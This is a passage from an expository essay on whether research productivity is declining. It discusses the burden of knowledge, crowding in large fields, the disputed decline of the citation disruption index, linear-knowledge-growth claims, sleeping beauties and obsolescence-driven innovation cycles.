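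The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those Charles Murray compiled separately for *Human Accomplishment*, which gives Huebner's list some support. The correlation shows that historians largely agree on what belongs in a history of technology, but they may share the same habits. Any such book has limited pages, and an author who gives each recent decade about the same space will list fewer events per person as population grows. Other biases raise the recent count. Huebner's source lists 37 events from space shuttle missions alone.

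Clancy describes a study by Peter Cauwels and Didier Sornette that uses a different list and finds a different peak. It counts exceptional physicists and biologists in two reference works. As a share of the population, their number rose from 1750 until about 1950 and then fell. Part of that fall may be because historians need time to recognize important work. A decline per person also does not show that each researcher found less, because much of the world's population growth in the 20th century took place in poor countries, where few people had the chance to do research.

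Huebner recognized this last problem and offered a second measure, patents granted to US residents divided by the US population. It peaked in 1916, and he thought it resembled a bell curve more than exponential growth. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) reports that the rate had halved by 1985 but had already recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. In 2019, US inventors received about 570 patents per million residents, compared with about 400 in 1915. Changes in patent law explain some of this increase, but the rate no longer fits a bell curve.

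## The cost of learning what is already known

One suspected cause of falling research productivity is the growth of knowledge itself. A library or a machine can pass intact from one generation to the next, but every researcher is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited speed. As the stock of knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, adds that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as the body of knowledge grows. He calls this the burden of knowledge. (He is not the Charles Jones who objected to Romer's model.)

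Researchers can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also learn a narrower field, but then they need colleagues who know the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the plan into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to one history of the invention, he was probably the only person in the world who did.

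### Older, narrower inventors in larger teams

Benjamin Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The patents name their inventors, so he could follow individual careers. He found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by entering their names and zip codes into a website of birthdays. He measured specialization by how often lone inventors moved between 414 fields from one patent to the next. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on.

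| Measure | Change over time | Where more knowledge lies behind a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 | Higher |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | Almost the same |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches fields | Down about 6 percent per decade | Lower |

Teams grew in all 36 broader categories of technology. In 34 of them, lone inventors became less likely to switch fields, and in 29, inventors' age at first patent rose. The ages are less reliable than the other measures because they cover only 7.5 percent of US inventors, all of whom had at least one patent not yet assigned to an employer. But Nobel Prize winners show a similar trend. Between 1873 and 1998, the age at which they did their great work rose by about 5.8 years per century, and the age at which they earned their highest degree rose by about 4.1.

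Inventors' age at first patent varies surprisingly little between fields. Teams behind drug patents are twice as large as those behind patents on amusement devices, yet inventors in both fields get their first patent at about 30. Jones's explanation is that fewer people enter a field with a lot to learn, so those who do face less competition and earn about as much over their lifetimes as inventors in other fields. They are therefore willing to get as much education as other inventors, but it covers a smaller share of their field's knowledge.

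His model also shows how the burden affects φ, the knowledge feedback. In simplified notation,

φ = h − s × k

Here h is the direct help that existing knowledge gives inventors, k is the percentage by which their expertise narrows when productivity rises by 1 percent, and s is the percentage by which their output of ideas falls when their expertise narrows by 1 percent. If h and s are both 0.5 and k is 1, φ is 0. Old knowledge still helps inventors, but a larger stock of it does not speed up discovery, because each inventor knows a smaller share of it.

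The burden of knowledge affects growth in the same way as a shortage of easy ideas, but better teaching would reduce only the burden. Estimates of φ that compare research effort with growth already include this burden, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

Starting later can't account for much of the fall in research productivity. If inventors work from age 31 to 65, starting 0.66 years later each decade shortens their careers by about 2 percent per decade. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply that research productivity falls by about 41 percent per decade. If the burden of knowledge is a major cause, most of its effect must come from narrower expertise, and Jones has no direct measure of how much narrower expertise reduces an inventor's output.

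Jones's best argument is that inventors now study for longer yet have become more specialized. If there were no more to learn than before, longer study should have made them broader. But the two trends could have separate causes. Richer societies can afford more schooling, bigger markets can support more specialists, and cheap communication makes teams easier to run. Jones also cited earlier findings that patents per researcher were falling, but Fort and colleagues have since found that patents per research dollar rose between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s.

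### When learning takes a whole lifetime

If the burden keeps growing, researchers might eventually have no time left to discover anything. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) explores this possibility. Mesoudi points out that British students learn mathematics in roughly the order it was discovered. They learn arithmetic, which the Babylonians had by about 2000 BC, at ages 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14, and calculus, from the late 17th century, at 16 to 18. Even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900.

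In his main model, knowledge is a chain of steps, and nobody can learn a step without knowing all the earlier ones. Each person has 1,000 units of effort to use in a lifetime. Copying a step from the previous generation takes 5 units, and trying to invent a new one takes 10.

Suppose every attempt at invention succeeds. The first generation has nothing to copy, so it invents 100 steps. The second uses 500 units to copy them and the other 500 to invent 50 more. The total rises to 150, then 175, then 187, and eventually stops at 199, because copying 199 steps takes 995 units and the remaining 5 are too few to invent another. In Mesoudi's simulations, about half the possible inventions don't work, which slows the approach to the limit.

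A larger population doesn't remove this limit. It helps at first because someone is more likely to find a good version of each step, but each step has only 100 versions. When people copy the best version of every step, adding more than about 100 people makes almost no difference.

The cap arises because everyone has a fixed budget and must learn the whole chain at a cost that never falls to zero. Mesoudi also tries a version in which the costs of learning and inventing fall as knowledge grows, as they might with printing or better instruments. Knowledge then follows an S-curve, growing slowly, speeding up and levelling out. It levels out because he doesn't let the cost of a step fall below 1 unit. Without that minimum, he notes, knowledge would accumulate without limit.

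He gets a similar result from a simpler model, adapted from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which each generation imperfectly copies its most skilled member. Skill rises forever if the loss from copying is fixed and small enough, but reaches a ceiling if the loss grows in proportion to skill.

These are good demonstrations of what could happen as learning takes more effort, but real researchers don't each learn everything. Two people who learn different chains can know about twice as much between them. Mesoudi acknowledges that having only one chain is a limitation, and that combining separate lines of knowledge is probably a major source of innovation. Specialization therefore lets a community know more than one person could learn, provided that its members can keep track of what the others know.

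### Attention in large fields

Keeping track of a field gets harder as its researchers publish more. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations and the least-cited half received 43.7 percent. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received 16.7 percent and the least-cited half received slightly above 20 percent.

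The leading papers also change less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. The correlation was 0.25 for fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers on average received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer.

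Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which gives authors an incentive to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete with each other, and when too many arrive at once, none holds people's attention long enough to spread gradually. In small fields, papers that reached the most-cited 0.1 percent typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, papers got there in less than a year or not at all.

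They also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests it has replaced that work. The table gives their estimated shares and the number of papers those shares imply.

| Papers a year in the field | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive papers, share | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Disruptive papers, number | 490 | 2,700 | 13,000 |
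| Papers in the most disruptive 5 percent, share | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Papers in the most disruptive 5 percent, number | 88 | 360 | 600 |

As a field grows, the shares of its papers that are disruptive or highly disruptive fall steeply, but there are still more of both. A field that grows a hundredfold produces about 27 times as many disruptive papers and 7 times as many highly disruptive ones. If citations are a fair guide, large fields have strongly diminishing returns but still produce new ideas.

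It is also unclear whether size causes these patterns, since fields usually grow as they age. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans suggest that a young field might explore until it finds a fruitful set of central papers, which then attract more researchers. They find that size matters even after allowing for time, but they can't rule out this explanation. A stable set of central papers could even reduce the burden of knowledge, since newcomers would know what to read first.

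These results mainly concern the duplication parameter λ, because they compare fields by how much people publish each year, not by how much is already known. Crowding could seriously harm a field even if a larger stock of knowledge made each researcher faster.

### Why a hundred times the people might be ten times as fast

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, July 2026) presents a mathematical model that gives one reason why λ might be low. Knowledge is again a single line of steps. Each of N researchers acts at random times, on average once per unit of time, and either innovates, which moves that researcher one step forward, or assimilates, which means copying someone further ahead.

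In the best-informed version, everyone knows who is in the lead. The leaders innovate, and everyone else copies them. Suppose there are 100 researchers and one has just moved ahead. The chance that this person acts next is only 1 in 100. If someone else acts first, that person catches up, and the chance that the next action comes from a leader rises to 2 in 100, then 3 in 100, and so on. On average it takes about 12 actions before a leader innovates, so the community advances about 8 steps per unit of time. For large N, the speed is approximately

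√(2N / π)

With 10,000 researchers, the speed is about 80 steps. A hundred times as many people are only ten times as fast, so λ is 0.5. Innovations make up about 8 percent of all actions in the community of 100 and 0.8 percent in the community of 10,000. People spend the rest of their time catching up.

No other rule for choosing between innovation and assimilation can beat this speed in the model. Researchers who don't know who is ahead do far worse, because they have to decide at random whether to innovate and whom to copy. The community's speed then never exceeds about 1.44 steps per unit of time, however large the community is, compared with 1 step for a lone researcher who always innovates.

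Nunn and colleagues note that this could explain part of the fall in research productivity without ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the estimate of φ for the US economy rises from −2.4 to −0.7. In the model, φ is 0 because a fixed number of researchers advances at a constant speed no matter how much they know.

The square-root relationship depends on everyone following the same line of research. A thousand researchers on one line advance about 25 steps per unit of time, but ten lines of 100 researchers advance about 80 steps in total. Nunn and colleagues think that real knowledge probably branches like a tree, so specialization could avoid much of the loss. But copying takes a single action in their model no matter how far behind someone is. The model therefore leaves out the extra time it takes to learn a larger stock of knowledge, which Benjamin Jones and Mesoudi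 consider the most important obstacle.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used a version of the burden argument against Kurzweil. They thought that building human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the mind, which would come slowly. Their reason, quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, was that understanding a natural system more deeply takes "more and more specialized knowledge" and ever more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake, and their main example was the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation to explain.

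Research slows because scientists need more specialized knowledge, which takes more effort to learn, and because the problem itself turns out to be more complicated than it first appeared. Both effects would lower φ, but neither has to make it negative, since new instruments and theories could help more than the added complexity hurts.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because its design has to fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He concluded that most of the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. This is a good reply to the claim that every part needs its own explanation. But a short design can still be hard to understand. For example, people have studied chess for centuries, even though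 its rules fit on a page.

Allen and Greaves were wrong about what AI would require. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to AI in their argument: understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Engineers have made most of their progress by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, which is closest to the third route. These systems can write software and answer questions in many fields, although neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how the brain does so. The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but AI researchers didn't have to wait for a detailed understanding of the brain.

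### Learning less by knowing better

Progress can also make old learning unnecessary. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that discoveries inherently get harder because people must first learn more old ones. One reason for doubt is that a better theory can replace several worse ones. Schoolchildren don't learn the Babylonians' base-60 numbers before decimals, and programmers don't need to know how to make a transistor.

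Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes around the Sun is the classic example. WCAI's *Burden of Knowledge Demands New Kind of Innovator* (2015) notes that the idea got Galileo into trouble with the Inquisition and that children now learn it in elementary school. In Ptolemy's earlier system, planets move on small circles called epicycles, which move around larger circles. Astronomers before Copernicus had to master this system, but hardly anyone learns to calculate with it now.

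But Copernicus also used epicycles, and his system was not much easier to work with. The great simplification came later, with Kepler's elliptical orbits and Newton's law of gravity. These theories made it much quicker to learn what astronomers knew in 1543, but they also gave astronomers far more to investigate. A student today has to learn Newton's mechanics and a good deal of later physics before doing research.

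The patent data offer a rough test of which effect is larger. If new theories and tools were reducing the total amount to learn, inventors should have started younger, worked in smaller teams or switched fields more easily. Benjamin Jones found the opposite on all three measures, even though personal computers and electronic databases spread during the period he studied. These tools may have slowed the growth of the burden, but they apparently didn't reverse it. His data end in 1999, and he allows that a future scientific revolution could simplify knowledge enough to reduce the burden.

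Using a result also takes less learning than improving it. A programmer can write software without knowing how transistors work, but designing a better transistor requires that knowledge. Tools that let people use old knowledge without learning it therefore help more when progress comes from combining existing parts than when it requires changing them.

### Can AI do the reading?

AI systems can search and summarize thousands of papers for a researcher, which might reduce the effort of learning by more than any earlier tool did. In Mesoudi's example, halving the effort needed to copy a step raises the limit from 199 steps to 397. Halving the effort needed to invent a step raises it only to 200, though people reach it sooner. There is still a limit, because learning always takes some effort.

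The potential gain in Nunn and colleagues' model is larger. An AI system that told 1,000 poorly informed researchers who was ahead and helped them catch up could raise their speed from at most 1.44 steps to about 25. If it let them absorb each advance instantly, they would all stay at the front and make 1,000 steps, and λ would be 1.

Reading a summary of a result may not give someone enough understanding to take the next step. Benjamin Jones assumes that broad knowledge helps people come up with ideas, partly by giving them more to combine. A chemist who has never heard of a statistical method won't ask an AI system to explain it, although a system that suggested it unprompted could help.

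AI systems that do the research themselves would avoid more of the burden. Every human researcher has to learn from the beginning, but developers can train a model once and run many copies that all start with the same knowledge. The copies would still have to absorb what the others discovered after training, which is the problem in Nunn and colleagues' model.

The study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, cited earlier for finding that AI narrows the range of topics, gives some evidence of what has happened so far. In its sample of about 41 million natural science papers, scientists who used AI published more than those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects about 1.4 years earlier. First-time inventors lost about that much time over two decades in Jones's data.

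But scientists who take up AI may already be more ambitious or better funded, so the tools may not fully explain the results. The study also goes back to 1980, and for most of that time scientists used AI to analyze data, not to read papers. We therefore can't tell from its results how much easier today's AI systems make it to learn what is already known.

The same study found that AI use also reduced scientists' engagement with each other's work by 22 percent. The range of topics likely narrowed in part because AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws researchers toward established problems. Individual scientists can then advance their careers faster while scientists as a group explore less.

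More papers could also add to the crowding that Chu and Evans describe. Suppose AI triples the output of a field that publishes 10,000 papers a year. If the pattern they found is causal and continues to hold, the share of disruptive papers would fall from 27 percent to about 19 percent. The number of disruptive papers would slightly more than double, from 2,700 to about 5,800.

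## How much later research builds on new findings

New findings enlarge the usable stock of knowledge only if they stay useful. The 100 researchers in the earlier example have 1,000 results and add 50 a year. If 5 percent of all results stop helping anyone each year, they also lose 50, and the stock stays at 1,000. This loss is called obsolescence, and it can happen even to true findings. For example, a correct measurement of how vacuum tubes overheat is of little help to a chip designer.

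Nobody can observe directly whether a finding helps later researchers. The usual substitute is to count how often they cite it.

### What falling citations can mean

According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), well-cited papers commonly get most of their citations within three to five years of publication. A literature's half-life measures how quickly it ages. If half the works that physicists cite this year are less than eight years old, the half-life of the physics literature is eight years.

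A short citation half-life may reflect only the growth of a literature rather than rapid obsolescence. Suppose a literature doubles every 15 years and authors choose what to cite at random from everything published. Half of all papers are then less than 15 years old and get half the citations, so the half-life is 15 years even though no paper has become less useful with age.

Citations also fall when a result becomes common knowledge. Engineers use calculus every day without citing Newton or Leibniz, and biologists seldom cite anyone for the double helix. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Once a result is in textbooks, instruments and software, people no longer need the original paper, even though they still depend on the result. A fall in citations alone therefore may not show whether researchers have absorbed a result or abandoned it.

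### The disruption index

One way to get more out of citations is to look at which papers authors cite together. Chu and Evans did this when they counted disruptive papers, which later authors tend to cite without the older work behind them. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017, expresses this as a number:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the new paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. Researchers usually count citations over five years.

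Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with one of its references, and four cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2) / 12, or 0.33. If the six and the two were reversed, it would be −0.33. The scale runs from 1, when every later paper cites only the new paper, to −1, when every later paper cites it together with its references.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) uses an index of disruptiveness to compare two Nobel-winning papers that each received more than 100 citations within five years. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it made rival models irrelevant. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to calculate how electrons behave, scores −0.22. The index measures how a paper relates to earlier work, so a low score doesn't mean the paper was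 unimportant.

In their main analysis, Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and for millions of US patents. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The index also declined for papers in leading journals and for Nobel-winning discoveries. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed nearly constant.

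These results are hard to interpret as evidence about the premise, though many people took them to mean that science was slowing down. If new papers displace their predecessors less often, old findings stay in use for longer, which should make the stock of useful knowledge larger. Park and colleagues also found that the average age of cited work was rising. They suggest that researchers can't keep up with new work and fall back on what they know, but the average would also rise if old findings were staying useful for longer.

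The constant number of highly disruptive works is a bigger problem for the premise. Research effort and the stock of knowledge both grew enormously over the period, so if these works are the discoveries that matter most, researchers became less productive at making them, which would make φ negative.

Park and colleagues also tested directly whether fields with more earlier work produce more disruptive work. They found a positive effect for papers and a negative one for patents. To explain the mixed result, they propose that researchers use a shrinking share of the earlier work available, since they increasingly cite the same popular works and their own.

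### Missing references

The index has a weakness that turned out to matter a lot. If a database has no references for a paper, the index can't count citations to those references, so B and R are both zero. Any such paper with at least one citation then gets the maximum score of 1. The table shows how the example above changes when the references are missing, and when the author cites one more paper.

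| Case | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Database has no references for the paper | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Author also cites a famous paper that 88 others cite | 6 | 2 | 92 | 0.04 |

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue that the missing references in the second row explain most of the reported decline. Because of a bug in plotting software, the original study's charts of how scores were distributed omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

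They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. In the original documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Entries with missing references become rarer over time, so better record-keeping would look like declining disruption. An error common to the whole database would also affect all fields in much the same way, which could explain why the decline was so similar across them. Park and colleagues had taken that similarity as evidence against the idea that researchers had used up the easy discoveries, since different fields would presumably run out at different times.

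The original analysis of patents has a related problem, because it left out citations to patents granted before 1976. A 1980 patent that cites 13 patents from 1958 to 1974 therefore appears to cite nothing. Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored these citations in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023). With the original method, the average index falls from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. With the older citations, it falls only from 0.09 to 0.05, so the cutoff accounts for 88 percent of the decline. They also found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially after 2008.

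### Longer reference lists

The last row of the table shows another problem that arises even when the records are perfect. Adding one famous paper to the reference list cuts the score from 0.33 to 0.04, although the citations to the new paper haven't changed. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this growth pushes the index toward zero whether or not science is changing.

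They tested the argument on artificial citation networks that grow the same way as the real literature. The average index fell about as much as in the original study. When they stopped the reference lists from getting longer after a certain point, the index began to rise.

They also compared articles in the journal *PNAS*, which began publishing some in a longer, online-only format in 2011. The online-only articles had an average of 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but were otherwise very similar. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference.

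Petersen and colleagues analyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After controlling for the number of references, authors and citations, they found that disruption changed very little over time, with a slight rise after 2008. This is good evidence that disruption did not fall much in those two decades, but the original study found the steepest declines before 1995.

### What remains of the decline

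*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) replies to Holst and colleagues using their statistical model, which treats papers without references separately. The index still declines, by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. Park and colleagues point out that the decline for papers is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131.

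They also criticize SciSciNet, the free database that Holst and colleagues used for much of their analysis. About a fifth of the entries they could match were not research. These included 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books, which would not be expected to cite earlier work. Holst and colleagues had looked up 100 papers. Web of Science, the main database of the original study, contained 48 of them and had the references for 45 of those, so the sample greatly overstates how often references are missing from the original data. But Holst and colleagues had also removed the perfect scores from Web of Science, and the decline almost vanished there too. Removing them all may go too far, since it excludes any paper that truly earned a 1.

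The table puts the main estimates side by side. They come from different methods, so only the large differences matter.

| Data | Period | Fall in the average index |
|---|---|---|
| Social science papers, original study | 1945–2010 | 0.48 |
| Physical science papers, original study | 1945–2010 | 0.36 |
| All papers, treating those without references separately | 1945–2010 | 0.08 |
| Patents, original method | 1980–2010 | 0.34 |
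| Patents, treating those without references separately | 1980–2010 | 0.16 |
| Patents, with pre-1976 citations restored | 1980–2010 | 0.04 |

The original authors calculate that the decline for papers is only about a fifth as large as the declines they first reported. Most of the reported decline could therefore be an artefact, as the critics argue, even if some of it remains, as the authors maintain. Treating patents without references separately is not enough to remove the artefact, because many other patents are missing some of their references due to the 1976 cutoff.

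The two sides also describe the size of the change differently. The remaining 0.082 is about 4 percent of the scale from −1 to 1, but it would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile because most scores are very close to zero.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026. The critique's title now says that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, a milder claim than in the 2024 version. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still reports that almost the whole decline disappears after correction, but adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that a large decline remains. The Economist left the question open and noted that the two sides also disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science data properly.

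Park, Leahey and Funk's other main argument is that many studies agree with them. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they coauthored, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies apply some version of the same index to citation data, so they could share its faults, and the total overstates the amount of independent evidence.

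The studies that don't use citations are more informative. Bowen and colleagues analyzed the wording of US patents and found that the patents' average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies found declines in disruption among car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Even some of these studies may have a problem like the 1976 cutoff. The earliest phones in a database may look original only because it contains no predecessors. The inventory also lists exceptions where disruption rose, including AI research after 2014 and fetal surgery.

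A modest decline in disruption since 1945 therefore seems likely for papers, and the evidence for patents is weaker. But it's unclear whether a decline would be bad. In *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue that science advances mainly by refining and extending earlier work. They cite an analysis of 761 major discoveries, nearly all of which developed that way. They also argue that a high disruption score can be a sign of failure. If an author gives an old idea a new name, and readers cite the new version without knowing the old one, the paper looks disruptive even though the author discovered nothing new.

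### Counting ideas instead of papers

Another approach is to count something closer to ideas than papers are. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) counts how many different phrases appear in each sample of 10,000 phrases from the titles of about 3,000 scientific articles. A phrase has up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", and leaves out general words such as "study" and "method". If physicists use 6,000 different phrases per 10,000 in one period and only 4,000 in another, their work covers a narrower range of ideas in the second.

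The fixed sample is important because as a text gets longer, more of its words are repeats, so the proportion of different words falls even if the subject doesn't narrow. For example, if the number of titles grows a hundredfold and the number of different words grows tenfold, the proportion falls by 90 percent. Park and colleagues reported that the proportion of different words in paper titles fell by 76 to 88 percent between 1945 and 2010 and took this as further evidence of declining disruption. Part of that drop may reflect the growing number of papers.

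Milojević applied her method to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, covering 60 to 130 years. The periods when a field broadened did not always match the periods when it published more. Articles by large teams also covered a narrower range of concepts than the same number of articles by small teams. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) similarly reports that the number of papers in computational linguistics grew exponentially, while the number of distinct scientific terms per sample rose more slowly.

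These are good reasons not to treat the number of papers as the number of ideas, but they can't show how fast the total number of ideas grew. The number of different phrases in a sample measures how varied a field is at a given time, not how much it has accumulated. A sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones, so the count has to level off even if scientists keep inventing concepts at an exponential rate.

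The number of papers could grow exponentially while the number of ideas grows linearly. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in one decade, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the third, and introduces 100 new concepts in each decade. After 30 years it has 7,000 papers and 300 concepts. The extra papers may test and extend existing ideas, repeat each other, or divide one result into several publications. Problems may also have become harder, so that each concept takes more papers to establish.

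### Does knowledge grow in a straight line?

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, studied 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Across science as a whole, the number of publications grew exponentially, while their measure of knowledge grew almost linearly. They found the same pattern in 19 disciplines and 292 narrower subjects, though growth occasionally sped up or slowed down. These changes were more likely when a field had produced a highly disruptive paper. Kang and colleagues suggest that people who believe knowledge is exploding have mistaken short periods of fast growth for the long-term trend.

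Their measure comes from information theory. They first calculate the entropy of the citation network, which is roughly how uncertain someone would be about which paper is at the end of a randomly chosen citation. They then calculate how much uncertainty remains once that person knows how papers descend from one another. They treat the difference, the uncertainty that this structure removes, as knowledge.

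This measure can't grow exponentially for long, whatever happens in science. The uncertainty in choosing among N papers is at most log₂ N bits, so each doubling of the literature raises the limit by only one bit, from about 20 bits for a million papers to 21 for two million. If the literature doubles at regular intervals, the limit rises in a straight line, like Price's logarithm of the number of papers, and the measure has to stay below it. The result is therefore weak evidence that knowledge itself grew linearly.

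Jones's model gives another reason for doubt. In it, exponentially growing research effort eventually produces exponential growth in knowledge at any fixed φ below 1, so knowledge could keep growing linearly only if φ kept falling. That might happen, but it's simpler to suppose that the measure behaves like the logarithm of knowledge.

Kang and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't use citations. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and compared the years between proposal and proof. The average wait had not changed significantly. More mathematicians with more theorems to draw on should prove equally hard conjectures faster, so this is some evidence against the middle reading. But later conjectures may be harder, and 61 is a small sample. The list also ends in 2024 at the latest, so it mainly reflects what people could prove without much help from AI.

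Xiangyi Meng, a physicist who was not involved in the study, called the linear result "surprising" and "somewhat pessimistic" in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024). He thought the true curve might bend slightly upward. He also doubted that papers are a good basis for judging efficiency, because their quality varies so widely, and suggested using research funding instead.

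### Sleeping beauties

All of these measures cover only what researchers have used so far. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) recounts that Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in plants was not accepted for three decades. Anyone judging it by its influence after ten or twenty years would have thought it a dead end. Katalin Karikó's research on messenger RNA also received little recognition for years, then became important for COVID-19 vaccines and won her a Nobel Prize.

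A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts attention. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke and colleagues (2015) developed a score for this, the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. The further its yearly citations fall below that line, and the longer they stay there, the higher the score. Many of the highest-scoring papers became important in a different discipline from the one that first published them. Their findings had been useful all along, but the people who could use them worked in another field or had not yet started the work that needed them.

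One community can also ignore a paper while another is using it. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated beauty coefficients for 852,919 papers, once using citations from other papers and once using citations from patents. The correlation between the two coefficients was only 0.09, so whether scientists ignored a paper for years and then discovered it barely predicts whether inventors did the same.

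These cases show that a neglected finding can be useful, but not that most neglected papers are valuable. Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that a deeply neglected paper's chance of rediscovery falls rapidly the longer it goes unnoticed. Late citations can also be misleading. A 1986 physics paper became a standard example of a sleeping beauty in 2004, and researchers in marketing and management science now cite it as an example of one, not for its physics.

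### When old knowledge gets in the way

Obsolescence reduces the stock of useful knowledge, which slows discovery if φ is positive and makes new ideas easier to find if φ is negative. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make innovation rise and fall repeatedly without any outside shock.

In their model, the stock of knowledge in each period is whatever survives from the previous period plus the new ideas. If half becomes obsolete each period, slightly under half of the old stock carries over, once it is measured against the long-run trend. Writing y for the stock divided by its trend value, the simplest version is

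next y = a × y + (1 − a) × y^φ

where a is about 0.49 or 0.50. A y of 1 means that knowledge is exactly on trend. The table shows what happens when it starts 20 percent above.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = −2 | 1.20 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| φ = −3.5 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 1.33 |

At −2, the extra knowledge makes new ideas scarce for a while, the stock dips slightly below trend, and the swings soon die out. At −3.5, new ideas become so scarce that they can't replace what goes out of date, and the stock falls well below trend. Discovery then gets so much easier that the stock overshoots again, and the swings never stop.

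With these settings, lasting cycles begin when φ falls below about −2.96. If φ is low enough, cycles of any length are possible, though the economy won't necessarily settle into them. The usual estimate for the US economy is about −2, which is in the stable range even with this very rapid obsolescence. If only 2 percent of knowledge became obsolete each period, φ would have to be close to −100 for lasting cycles to begin. Le Van and colleagues call their cycles a stress test of the theory and don't claim to have matched the parameters to a real economy.

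In the fuller version of the model, more knowledge also raises output, and some of the extra income pays for research. This partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a negative φ does not by itself make growth unstable.

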